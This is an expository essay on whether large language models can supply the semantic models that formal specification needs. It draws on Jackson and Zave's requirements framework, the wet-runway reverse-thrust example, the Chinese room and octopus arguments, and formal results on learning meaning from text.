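# Can Large Language Models Build the Semantic Models That Precise Specification Needs?

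## What a precise specification requires of a model of meaning

A specification states which behaviors of a system, such as a lift or a bank's software, are acceptable, and does so precisely enough that someone can check a given behavior against it. A formal specification is written in a language with mathematically defined meaning, such as Lean or TLA+, so that a computer can do part of the checking. People now ask large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to write specifications. The terms of a specification have to stand for definite things, but these models learn mostly by predicting text. Whether their specifications deserve trust depends partly on whether the models have learned what the terms stand for, or only the patterns in which the words occur.

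### Wish, specification and program

In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) limits the word "requirement" to conditions on the world outside the computer, whereas engineers use it for almost anything a customer insists on, including weight limits and deadlines. In one of his examples, a customer wants a lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. This requirement is about lift cars and floors. The program is a set of instructions for a computer, which can read a sensor and switch a motor but cannot directly detect or move the car. The specification lies between the requirement and the program. It describes what should happen at the boundary, in terms of events and states that the computer and the world share, and leaves the programmer to choose how to achieve it.

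Showing that the specification fulfils the customer's wish requires facts about the lift. In Jackson's version, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor is switched off. The specification can therefore be to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the right floor, and switch it off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is presumably good enough. Without knowing the stopping distance, nobody could tell whether this specification would stop the car close enough to the floor.

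Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave made this into a general account in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Its core fits on one line:

D, S ⊢ R

D is domain knowledge, meaning what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine. Jackson's paper uses E, for environment, instead of D. S is the specification and R is the requirement. The turnstile (⊢) means that R follows from D and S by logic alone. According to Zave, the framework also defines when the work of writing requirements is complete, which had been unclear.

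Jackson insists that the turnstile means entailment, so once D and S are established, R follows and nothing further needs checking. An ordinary conditional, "if D and S then R", would be another claim about the world that someone would have to check. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds that the premises must be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail any requirement.

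### What logicians mean by a model

This presupposes that D, S and R are sentences that can be true or false of something. In logic, that something is a semantic model. The model has a domain, which is the set of things to talk about, and an interpretation, which assigns each name a thing in the domain and each predicate the things it is true of. Truth conditions are the rules that then determine which sentences are true.

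Suppose the domain is three people, Ann, Ben and Cara. The interpretation assigns the set {Ann, Cara} to *Female* and the pairs (Ann, Ben) and (Ben, Cara) to *Parent*, with the parent first. *Parent*(Ann, Ben) is true because that pair is in the set. "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true, "not A" is true when A is false, and "there is a y such that..." is true when at least one member of the domain makes the rest true. These rules determine whether a sentence is true even if nobody listed it in advance. Suppose we define *Grandmother*(x, z) as "x is female, and there is a y such that x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z". Then *Grandmother*(Ann, Cara) is true, with Ben as y. In a specification of a lift or an aircraft, the domain must also contain moments or states, because the sentences concern what is true now and what may be true next.

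Premises entail a conclusion when every model that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. A single model with true premises and a false conclusion shows that they do not entail it. Logicians write ⊨ for this relation, as van Lamsweerde does, and use the turnstile ⊢ to mean that a proof exists. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "every", the two relations hold in exactly the same cases.

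### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

Jackson's aircraft example shows what the formula can and cannot guarantee. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing and is very dangerous in the air, so the control software should keep it locked until the plane is down. The software has no direct way to sense "moving on the runway", but it can read sensors that send pulses when the wheels turn. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, credits the example to Jackson and sets it out as one requirement, one specification and two pieces of domain knowledge. With "if and only if" throughout, they are:

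- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel pulses are on.
- D1: the wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

The entailment is easy to verify. It involves four simple statements (reverse thrust is available, the pulses are on, the wheels are turning, the plane is moving on the runway), which allow sixteen combinations of true and false. S, D1 and D2 rule out all but two of these, the one where all four statements are true and the one where all four are false, and R holds in both.

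Now the plane lands on a film of water and its wheels slide without turning.

| Statement | On the wet runway | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | no pulses, wheels not turning | true |
| D2 | wheels not turning, plane moving on the runway | false |
| S | no pulses, no reverse thrust | satisfied |
| R | plane moving on the runway, no reverse thrust | violated |

The logic was valid and the machine satisfied S, but the second part of D was false, so nothing guaranteed R. Jackson distinguishes this kind of failure from programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

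The wording of R matters more than it seems to. Easterbrook's version allows reverse thrust "only when the aircraft is moving on the runway". Taken literally, this forbids reverse thrust at all other times but never requires it on the runway. A plane whose reversers never worked would comply, and on this reading the wet-runway case did not violate R. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, the course slides of Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), uses "iff" ("if and only if"), which is surely what everyone meant.

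The example simplifies a real accident. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers on Lufthansa flight 2904 would deploy only once the plane's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took at least 6,300 kg on each. They did not depend on wheel rotation. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift, would extend either on the same compression or when the wheels on both sides turned faster than 72 knots. The crew came in fast, with a tailwind over the permitted limit, and banked to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. Until then neither device worked, and the crew could not override the lock. The plane left the runway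 at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the seventy people aboard died.

The false assumption in the actual aircraft was roughly that a plane that has landed will have compressed both shock absorbers. Water on the runway then lengthened the stop. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the wheel assumption "might" explain the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw gave the crew's decisions as the cause and added that design features of the aircraft had affected their actions. In a later causal analysis, summarized in RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin found fundamental factors that the investigators had mentioned but not listed as causes. The textbook example is therefore unreliable as history, but its logical pattern still holds. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, describes the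 braking software as working to its specification while the plane ran out of runway.

### Designations

A proof can establish that R follows from D and S, but not that D2 is true, because D2 is a claim about wheels and water. Easterbrook makes the same distinction. A computer might settle whether the program meets S and whether S and D together yield R, since these are objective questions. But people have to judge whether D and R fit the world, and two competent people may disagree.

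A more basic difficulty is that no one can judge whether D2 is true without knowing what counts as "on the runway". For example, they would need to know whether the A320 was on the runway during the nine seconds after its right main gear touched down and before its left main gear did.

Zave and Jackson's tool for this is the designation. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course notes that follows their paper, defines it as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. Jackson gives this example:

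*Mother*(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

The left side gives a formal term, and the right side gives a rule, in ordinary language, for recognizing what the term refers to in the world. The rule needs careful wording because "x is the mother of y" leaves the reader unsure whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, and "natural mother" is still ambiguous in cases of surrogacy.

No formalism can supply the right-hand side, because a formal definition explains one term using others, and the chain has to stop at terms that have no formal definition. The formulas together don't fix the meaning of those terms either. In the family of Ann, Ben and Cara, a reader could interpret the three names as computer folders, *Parent* as "contains" and *Female* as "encrypted", and every true sentence would remain true. Van Lamsweerde says designation corresponds to what logicians call the interpretation,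 with the domain restricted to the part of the real world where the problem lies.

Jackson wants as few designated terms as possible, and only reliable ones. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight or whether two flights can combine into one. He advises designating planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognize without argument, and using them to define a "trip" as a take-off and the next landing of the same plane. In a warehouse, one can define the expected stock as the sum of all recorded movements in and out, but the actual stock needs its own designation, because somebody has to be able to go and count it. Anyone who says the two figures agree is then making a substantive claim, that no stock is being stolen.

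Even a good recognition rule has hard cases. "b is a bird" is precise enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. This imprecision also affects the final claim that the system meets its requirement, which can be no more accurate than the match between the terms and the things they refer to.

Readers who have no designations must rely on the text itself. Jackson describes how they guess what a term means from its everyday sense, then test the guess against each assertion they read. When an assertion seems false, they revise their guess rather than reject the assertion. A false statement can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, until the assertions contradict each other or the guesses become absurd.

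### Four requirements

A person or machine that writes or reads a specification must meet four requirements, which come from different parts of the formula D, S ⊢ R.

D, S and R are sentences, and most of them are new to the reader. The reader has to work out what each one means by *composition*, from its parts and the way they are joined, just as the meaning of *Grandmother* came from *Female* and *Parent*. A writer who gets composition wrong and uses "only if" where "if and only if" is needed produces a rule that a permanently locked reverser satisfies.

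The turnstile requires *entailment*, meaning that the truth of some sentences guarantees the truth of another. Without entailment, a machine can pass every test against S while R fails, because getting from S to R depended on a fact that nobody had stated.

The basic terms need *reference*, a link from each expression to the thing it stands for. Without it, a specification can have no internal errors and still describe the wrong object. Jackson's example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that operated the valve, and no one had written down what "valve shut" meant.

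Finally, R expresses someone's *intent*, which is what they want the requirement to mean, including what they leave unsaid. Linguists study part of this in pragmatics, which covers how context adds to what words mean. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of a person who shouts "What are you doing?" at someone hammering nails into an expensive coffee table. The person shouting also wants to know why, and wants the hammering to stop. If a model of meaning leaves out intent, the resulting system can do everything its customer wrote and still be useless to them.

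Van Lamsweerde's automatic handbrake is an example of this last failure. The brake is required to release when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to move off. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts and raises the engine speed, so the brake releases even though the driver doesn't want to move. The system still meets the requirement as written. If R had been "release the brake when the driver wants to start", one could equally call this a failure of domain knowledge. Which description fits depends on how much of the intent someone wrote down, so the border between failures of intent and the other three kinds is not perfectly sharp.

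In practice, a system can meet some of the four requirements without meeting the others. A proof checker handles composition and entailment very reliably within its formal language, but it has no access to what the terms stand for outside that language or to what anyone wanted.

### How a language model learns

A language model starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token. For a whole text the losses add up:

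L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. Suppose the text runs "the plane is still moving on the" and the next word is "runway". A network that gave "runway" a probability of one half incurs a loss of about 0.7 (with natural logarithms), and one that gave it one in a hundred incurs about 4.6. An algorithm then changes the network's internal numbers, its weights, by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model picks a token from its forecast, appends it and forecasts again.

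Text prediction remains the foundation, but developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's judgments of its replies, and tasks whose results a program can check. Many models also learn from images.

The loss is defined without reference to a domain, an interpretation or truth. The reason to expect meaning from it anyway is the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s, associated with the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Early computational versions counted which words appeared near which others, represented each word's counts as a vector (a long list of numbers), and measured similarity of meaning by how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction. The method is good at finding near-synonyms and related topics, but similarity is weaker than a truth condition. "Open" and "shut" occur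 in much the same sentences about valves, yet the difference between them was critical to the operators at Three Mile Island. Counts of single words also don't explain how the meaning of a clause comes from its parts.

A modern network uses far more than counts of neighboring words. It processes long passages at once, including the order of their tokens, and predicting the next token well may depend on who did what to whom several pages earlier. The text it processes also includes thousands of designations, since people write those in ordinary language. But text does not contain the mothers, valves and runways themselves, and researchers dispute whether meaning can be learned without them.

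## The case that text alone does not contain the meaning

The argument that symbols cannot supply their own meaning is older than language models. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) directed it against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching one batch of characters with another. The rules are so good that people outside take his replies for a Chinese speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer running a program also only follows rules for symbols.

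According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the argument rests on two claims: that brains cause minds, and that syntax, the rules about the shape and order of symbols, doesn't suffice for semantics. The lecture notes *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* base the second claim on the fact that one system of symbols can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. The family of Ann, Ben and Cara was a small example, since a reader could take them for computer folders.

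Critics often reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. For someone who needs a specification, it matters more that Searle assumes the room behaves perfectly. His argument therefore gives an engineer no reason to expect mistakes in its output.

Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) recall his example of a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese, so the person never learns what any of the words mean. Jackson's designations address the same problem in requirements.

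### The octopus and the bear

Computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extend the argument from running a program to learning a language. They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By "form" they mean the observable part of language, such as marks and sounds. By "meaning" they mean the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They claim that such a system also cannot learn conventional meaning, which stays the same across all uses of an expression and must be testable for truth against a model of the world.

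In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it writes "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful help.

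Bender and Koller put A's last question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A present-day chatbot gives sensible advice. This weakens one of their supporting points, that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies because people constantly have new things to say. Today's models clearly can reply without memorizing every pair. But the chatbot's answer doesn't refute Bender and Koller's overall argument, which covers only systems that learn from form alone, because developers now also train models on images and people's feedback.

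The octopus also overheard only two people, while a language model reads the work of millions, many of whom explain what a rope is and how to tie one. Bender and Koller answer that the quantity of text makes no difference. Their answer seems right about reference, since no amount of text would let the octopus pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It is less convincing about advice, because the octopus could give advice in words it had learned from other people's advice.

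In another of their examples, which is closer to specification, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but is never shown a program's inputs and outputs. They argue that the model should fail if asked to run a program, because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. They concede that much of that code contains unit tests, short programs that compare a result with the expected one, and that a learner equipped to recognize these would have partial grounding.

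The slogan of this position comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) People in conversation rely on common ground, meaning what they believe they share, and form a picture of each other's beliefs and intentions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that readers do the same with a model's text out of habit, and so find an intent in it that nobody had.

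Bender and Koller's evidence came partly from tests that models passed for the wrong reasons. In one case they describe, BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored very well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when two researchers added items that negated one part of the originals. This suggests that BERT had relied on telltale words. The result is good evidence about BERT and that test, but it can't establish that every model trained on text must work this way.

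### Statistics as a rival explanation

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus (2024) turns this claim into a testable hypothesis. Her Functioning Criterion is that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help causally explain what it does. The Semantic Hypothesis is that language models meet this criterion. The Statistical Hypothesis, which she prefers, is that they only track how words occur together. On this view, their output looks meaningful because people use words meaningfully, so the positions of words in text correlate with what they mean.

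Much of Titus's case depends on a distinction between carrying information and using it. Word2Vec, an early system that represents each word as a vector, can complete the analogy "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to ...". One subtracts the vector for "Switzerland" from the vector for "Swiss", adds the result to the vector for "Cambodia", and looks for the nearest word, which is ideally "Cambodian". The vectors therefore carry information about nationality. Tree rings also carry information about past droughts, but the tree does not use them as a record. She thinks that facts about where words occur fully explain how Word2Vec completes the analogy.

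Titus applies this to a psychological test. People read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that three word-vector systems gave the same answer, and suggested that similar representations might underlie the human judgment. Titus replies that "feminist" simply tends to occur near descriptions like Linda's.

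She prefers the Statistical Hypothesis mainly because it is simpler. Everyone agrees that the correlations exist, so an explanation that needs only them is preferable. This argument works well for the Linda example, where one can name the correlation. It works less well for a long chain of reasoning about an unfamiliar program, because an unspecified correlation could explain almost any success without predicting a particular one.

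Titus also accepts that a network might come to track meanings because doing so improves its predictions. To show this, researchers would have to change an internal state that supposedly stands for some fact and check that the output changes accordingly. They would also have to show that a semantic account predicts the changes better than one based on word statistics. The study she examined used a version of BERT that its developers had trained on hand-labeled examples of the structure being studied, so it couldn't show that text prediction alone had produced the result.

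### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. They therefore reach the stronger conclusion that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the cricket bat, yet most people would judge that what she said is false. Her intention apparently settled which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even an unambiguous word needs a speaker who intends to follow one set of conventions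 rather than another, because any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages. These intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the mammal leads her to say "bat".

For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model receives the same vector for "bat" whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat, but this is true only at the input. Each layer then alters the vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in an article about caves and a cricket report. They can still say that any set of vectors admits many interpretations, which is again the premise behind the Chinese room. They add that models learn only to predict tokens, so any intentions they had would be about tokens. This step is weak, because the process that produces a system doesn't limit what the system's states are about.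 Natural selection, for example, favored brains that helped their owners reproduce, yet people have intentions about cricket.

Some philosophers hold that a word's history in a community fixes what it refers to, whatever its user has in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. In Kripke's example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

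They accept that people can gain knowledge by reading a model's output, with the readers supplying the meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English although the ant had said nothing. They call what the passer-by supplies "ersatz meaning". The consequence for specifications is milder than the title suggests. An engineer who reads a generated specification, decides what each term means and adopts it as their own has supplied the missing intentions. But if two engineers disagree about a term, then on this argument they can't settle it by appealing to what the model meant.

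### What assertions can and cannot teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the unit tests that Bender and Koller conceded mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. A reader can infer from "assert x == 3" that x is 3 at that point, because programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold. The study examined how much a learner could get from such assertions under ideal conditions. The learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source of true answers, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then use these representations to judge without error whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

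Merrill and colleagues' first theorem is a positive result for learning from text. It shows that the learner always succeeds if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur, as "2+2" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches one that the oracle identifies as equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position. If "4" is the first string with the value four, then "2+2" and "1+3" both get the position of "4". Two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value. The result extends to other relations between meanings, including entailment.

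Variables break strong transparency because x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. For the second theorem, Merrill and colleagues build a family of small programming languages that differ only in a hidden constant m, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program contains a number n and prints whether n is less than m.

Suppose m is infinite and the learner asks about several values of n, the largest of them 1,000. Every answer is "true", but a language with m = 1,001 would have given the same answers, so the learner builds the same representations for both languages. A program with n = 5,000 prints "true" in one language and "false" in the other, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a language with a larger finite m would still give the same answers.

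The proof needs infinitely many candidate languages and a learner that is never wrong in any context. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key, because anyone who knows it can work out all the programs. A person who doesn't know m and can only run the programs is no better off than the learner, so the theorem describes a limit of finite evidence that applies to people too. In most real code, someone has written the constant down. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover natural language, though they expect natural language to be harder.

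*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the distinction by training GPT-2-style and RoBERTa-style models only on expressions in a language of propositional logic. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values. When the researchers removed this property and kept everything else the same, the ability dropped substantially. So the general claim that form contains no trace of meaning is too strong. In a suitable artificial language, form was enough for a network to work out which expressions are true, where truth depends on how an expression's parts combine.

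### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker means

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, August 2026) is about intent. The three main variables in its result are M, the meaning the speaker intends; U, the utterance; and C, the context. The context covers everything except the current utterance, including who is speaking, what they can see and what they said before.

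They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a reader knows the utterance. It splits into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who shares the whole context. Cheng and Cotterell assume this ambiguity is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part is the information that the context adds about the utterance's meaning.

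The uncertainty limits how often a reader can be right. Let k be the number of possible meanings and e the probability that the reader picks the wrong one. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(e) + e · log₂(k − 1)

The right side is the largest uncertainty compatible with an error rate of e. H₂(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. When the guess is wrong, the true meaning is one of the other k − 1, which adds at most log₂(k − 1) bits. So e cannot be small if the utterance leaves a lot of uncertainty about the meaning. The same limit holds for any internal representation that a network computes from the utterance, because computation cannot add information about the meaning.

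Suppose a customer writes "lock the account after three failed logins". This could mean three in a row, three within an hour, three within a day, three from the same device, or three ever. If the sentence leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which of the five is meant, Fano's inequality requires 1.5 ≤ H₂(e) + 2e, where e is the reader's error rate, H₂ is the binary entropy function, and the 2 is log₂(5 − 1). The smallest e that satisfies this is about 0.306, which makes the right side about 0.89 + 0.61 = 1.5, so no reader can be right more than about 69% of the time.

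A reader reaches this ceiling if one meaning has a probability of 69.4% and the other four share the rest equally. But one meaning at 50% and two at 25% each also give 1.5 bits, and then the best guess is right only half the time. If the context removes 1.2 of the 1.5 bits, leaving 0.3, e can fall to about 0.037, which raises the ceiling to about 96%.

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances always had the same meaning, while the context fully determined the meaning of the other five. The languages differed in how often speakers used each type of utterance. For every language, they trained small networks on 10,000 examples without the contexts, and the best accuracy stayed below the bound.

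That had to happen if the mathematics is right, and the formula's ceiling can be well above what is achievable. In the language where 40% of the utterances have a fixed meaning, the ceiling is about 66%, but the best strategy is right only 46% of the time. It gets those 40% right and guesses a tenth of the rest correctly.

The next test used Mandarin, in which speakers can omit a pronoun when the listener can work it out. After dinner, for example, someone can ask a friend just the Mandarin for "have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines of television subtitles, 20.3% of which omitted the pronoun, and used the internal states of six models to predict which of twelve pronouns each line contained or implied. A simple baseline, which copied the pronoun if the line contained one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time but got only about a quarter of the omitted pronouns.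 The models did not do much better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling of 93 or 94%. Three of the six had also learned from images, but this hardly helped, presumably because none of them could see the scene.

In the third test, a speaker and a listener saw the same three color chips, and the speaker described one of them, for example as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose the right chip. They asked how precisely one could recover the color from the words alone, and counted a guess as correct if it lay within 0.2 of the true color in a space whose three dimensions each run from 0 to 1. They calculated a ceiling of 70% on accuracy, and all the models stayed below it.

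Neither figure is an exact limit. For Mandarin, Cheng and Cotterell counted only thirteen forms of utterance (the twelve pronouns and the gap). This ignores clues in the rest of the sentence, which a better reader might use to exceed 94%. For color, they estimated the remaining uncertainty with a classifier built on a language model's features, and a better classifier might have found less uncertainty. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

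### What remains when the model has the documents

Despite its title, the paper describes a limit on what a reader can recover from a single utterance without its context. The limit applies equally to a person who sees only the customer's sentence about failed logins. Cheng and Cotterell leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so the limit doesn't apply to a reader who can ask the customer which of the five rules they want.

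Much of a software project's context is itself text. Let W be the written part of the context and X the rest. The same arithmetic then gives

H(M|U,W) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;X|U,W)

A model that has read the project's documents, code and earlier messages lacks only what X would add. In the login example, the existing code may reset its counter after each successful login, which points to "three in a row". In an old email, someone may complain about staff locking themselves out over several weeks, which rules out "three ever". If W removes 1.2 bits, the model's ceiling is 96%, the same as for anyone with those files. The rest may depend on something the customer said in a corridor. The calculation also assumes the customer already means one of the five rules. If they have never thought about it, they have no intended rule to recover yet.

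More documents would not answer every objection. The man in Searle's room would only have more Chinese text, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still find no intentions in the model. Cheng and Cotterell's theorem doesn't address Harnad's problem, because it gives the reader the best possible rule for getting from utterances to meanings, which assumes that someone has already linked words to things. Documents can supply part of that link through written designations, but only if someone wrote them and they are true. At Three Mile Island, no one had written down what "valve shut" meant, so an engineer or a model with only the plant's documents could not have learned that the valve was open.

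## The case that language models acquire meaning from use

People who think language models acquire meaning disagree about where it comes from. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning lies in the relations between pieces of text, such as the step from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning links words to things. It might come from inside the network, through how the network organizes its representations, or from outside, through the people whose words the network learned. Some philosophers grant it only to chatbots, which are language models trained further on dialogue and usually on human feedback. These distinctions allow sixteen combinations. Søgaard finds five in the literature and defends a sixth.

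| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes, from the structure of the model's representations |
| 4 | yes | yes, from a community's use of words |
| 5 | yes | only in chatbots, from human feedback |
| 6 (Søgaard) | yes | yes, from both structure and use |

Searle holds the first position, as do Bender and Koller. Søgaard suspects that they would accept the second if pressed, because otherwise they must say that a model has memorized every inference it makes. Models are too small to memorize more than a fraction of their training text, and they can handle sentences that weren't in it. But under Titus's Statistical Hypothesis, a network could handle new sentences by applying regularities about where words occur. The first position is therefore harder to dismiss than Søgaard suggests.

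### Meaning from inference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold the second position. They draw on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its inferential connections with other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, so its meaning can't be a link to an object. It depends on what would be true of such a machine, for example that it would never stop and would need no fuel. People rely on connections like these whenever they write, so text is a rich source of evidence about how concepts are connected.

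Søgaard calls the result a world model, meaning a graph of concepts that covers a good share of everyday life and whose links people can interpret, such as "a car is a kind of vehicle". By this definition WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, is also a world model. The definition is less demanding than the logician's definition of a semantic model, which requires rules for deciding when a new sentence is true.

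Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list several objections to the theory that meaning comes from inferential roles. If meaning depends on the whole network of connections, changing one connection could alter every meaning in the system. Truth conditions are also hard to derive from inferential roles. Finally, Ned Block, an early proponent of the theory, included links to perception and action in a concept's role, and a model trained only on text doesn't have those links in any straightforward sense.

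If the theory is right, text can supply much of what *entailment* requires, since a model that has learned the role of "grandmother" can infer that a grandmother is female. Whether text can also supply *reference* remains open, because the inferences about Ann, Ben and Cara hold for computer folders too. An alternative interpretation is much harder to think of when it has to fit all of English, but logic alone doesn't rule one out.

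### Reading entailment off probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, make part of this idea precise. They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Sentence x entails sentence y when every world in x's set is also in y's. A language model has access only to texts by people who have beliefs about these worlds. They prove that the probabilities of the texts can still be used to work out which sets lie inside which others.

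It needs an assumption about how people choose what to say. In the simplest version, speakers pick at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences they believe to be true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose a plane is equally likely to be on the runway, on a taxiway or in the air, and the language has only three sentences: "it is on the runway", "it is on the ground" and "it is in the air". When the plane is on the runway, the first two are true and a speaker picks each half the time. In the other two cases, only one sentence is true. The text "runway, ground" then has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The text "runway, runway" has the same probability, which shows that being on the runway entails being on the ground. The text "ground, runway" also has a probability of 1/12, but "ground,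 ground" has 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12, because "it is on the ground" is the only true sentence when the plane is on a taxiway. These probabilities differ, so being on the ground doesn't entail being on the runway.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. In world w, the probability of a text z is proportional to

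exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is the information that z gives the listener about w, c is the cost of producing z, and α sets how much information counts. The listener takes in everything, so a sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said adds no information. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares going on to say y with stopping. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" is as pointless as it would be after "I have a cat". The cost of y affects both sides equally and cancels out.

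"Ideal" in the paper's title means that the model's probabilities are exactly right. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability of a sentence that wasn't in its training data, but the formula also needs p(yy), the probability of a sentence followed by itself. People so rarely say the same thing twice in a row that training does little to make this estimate accurate.

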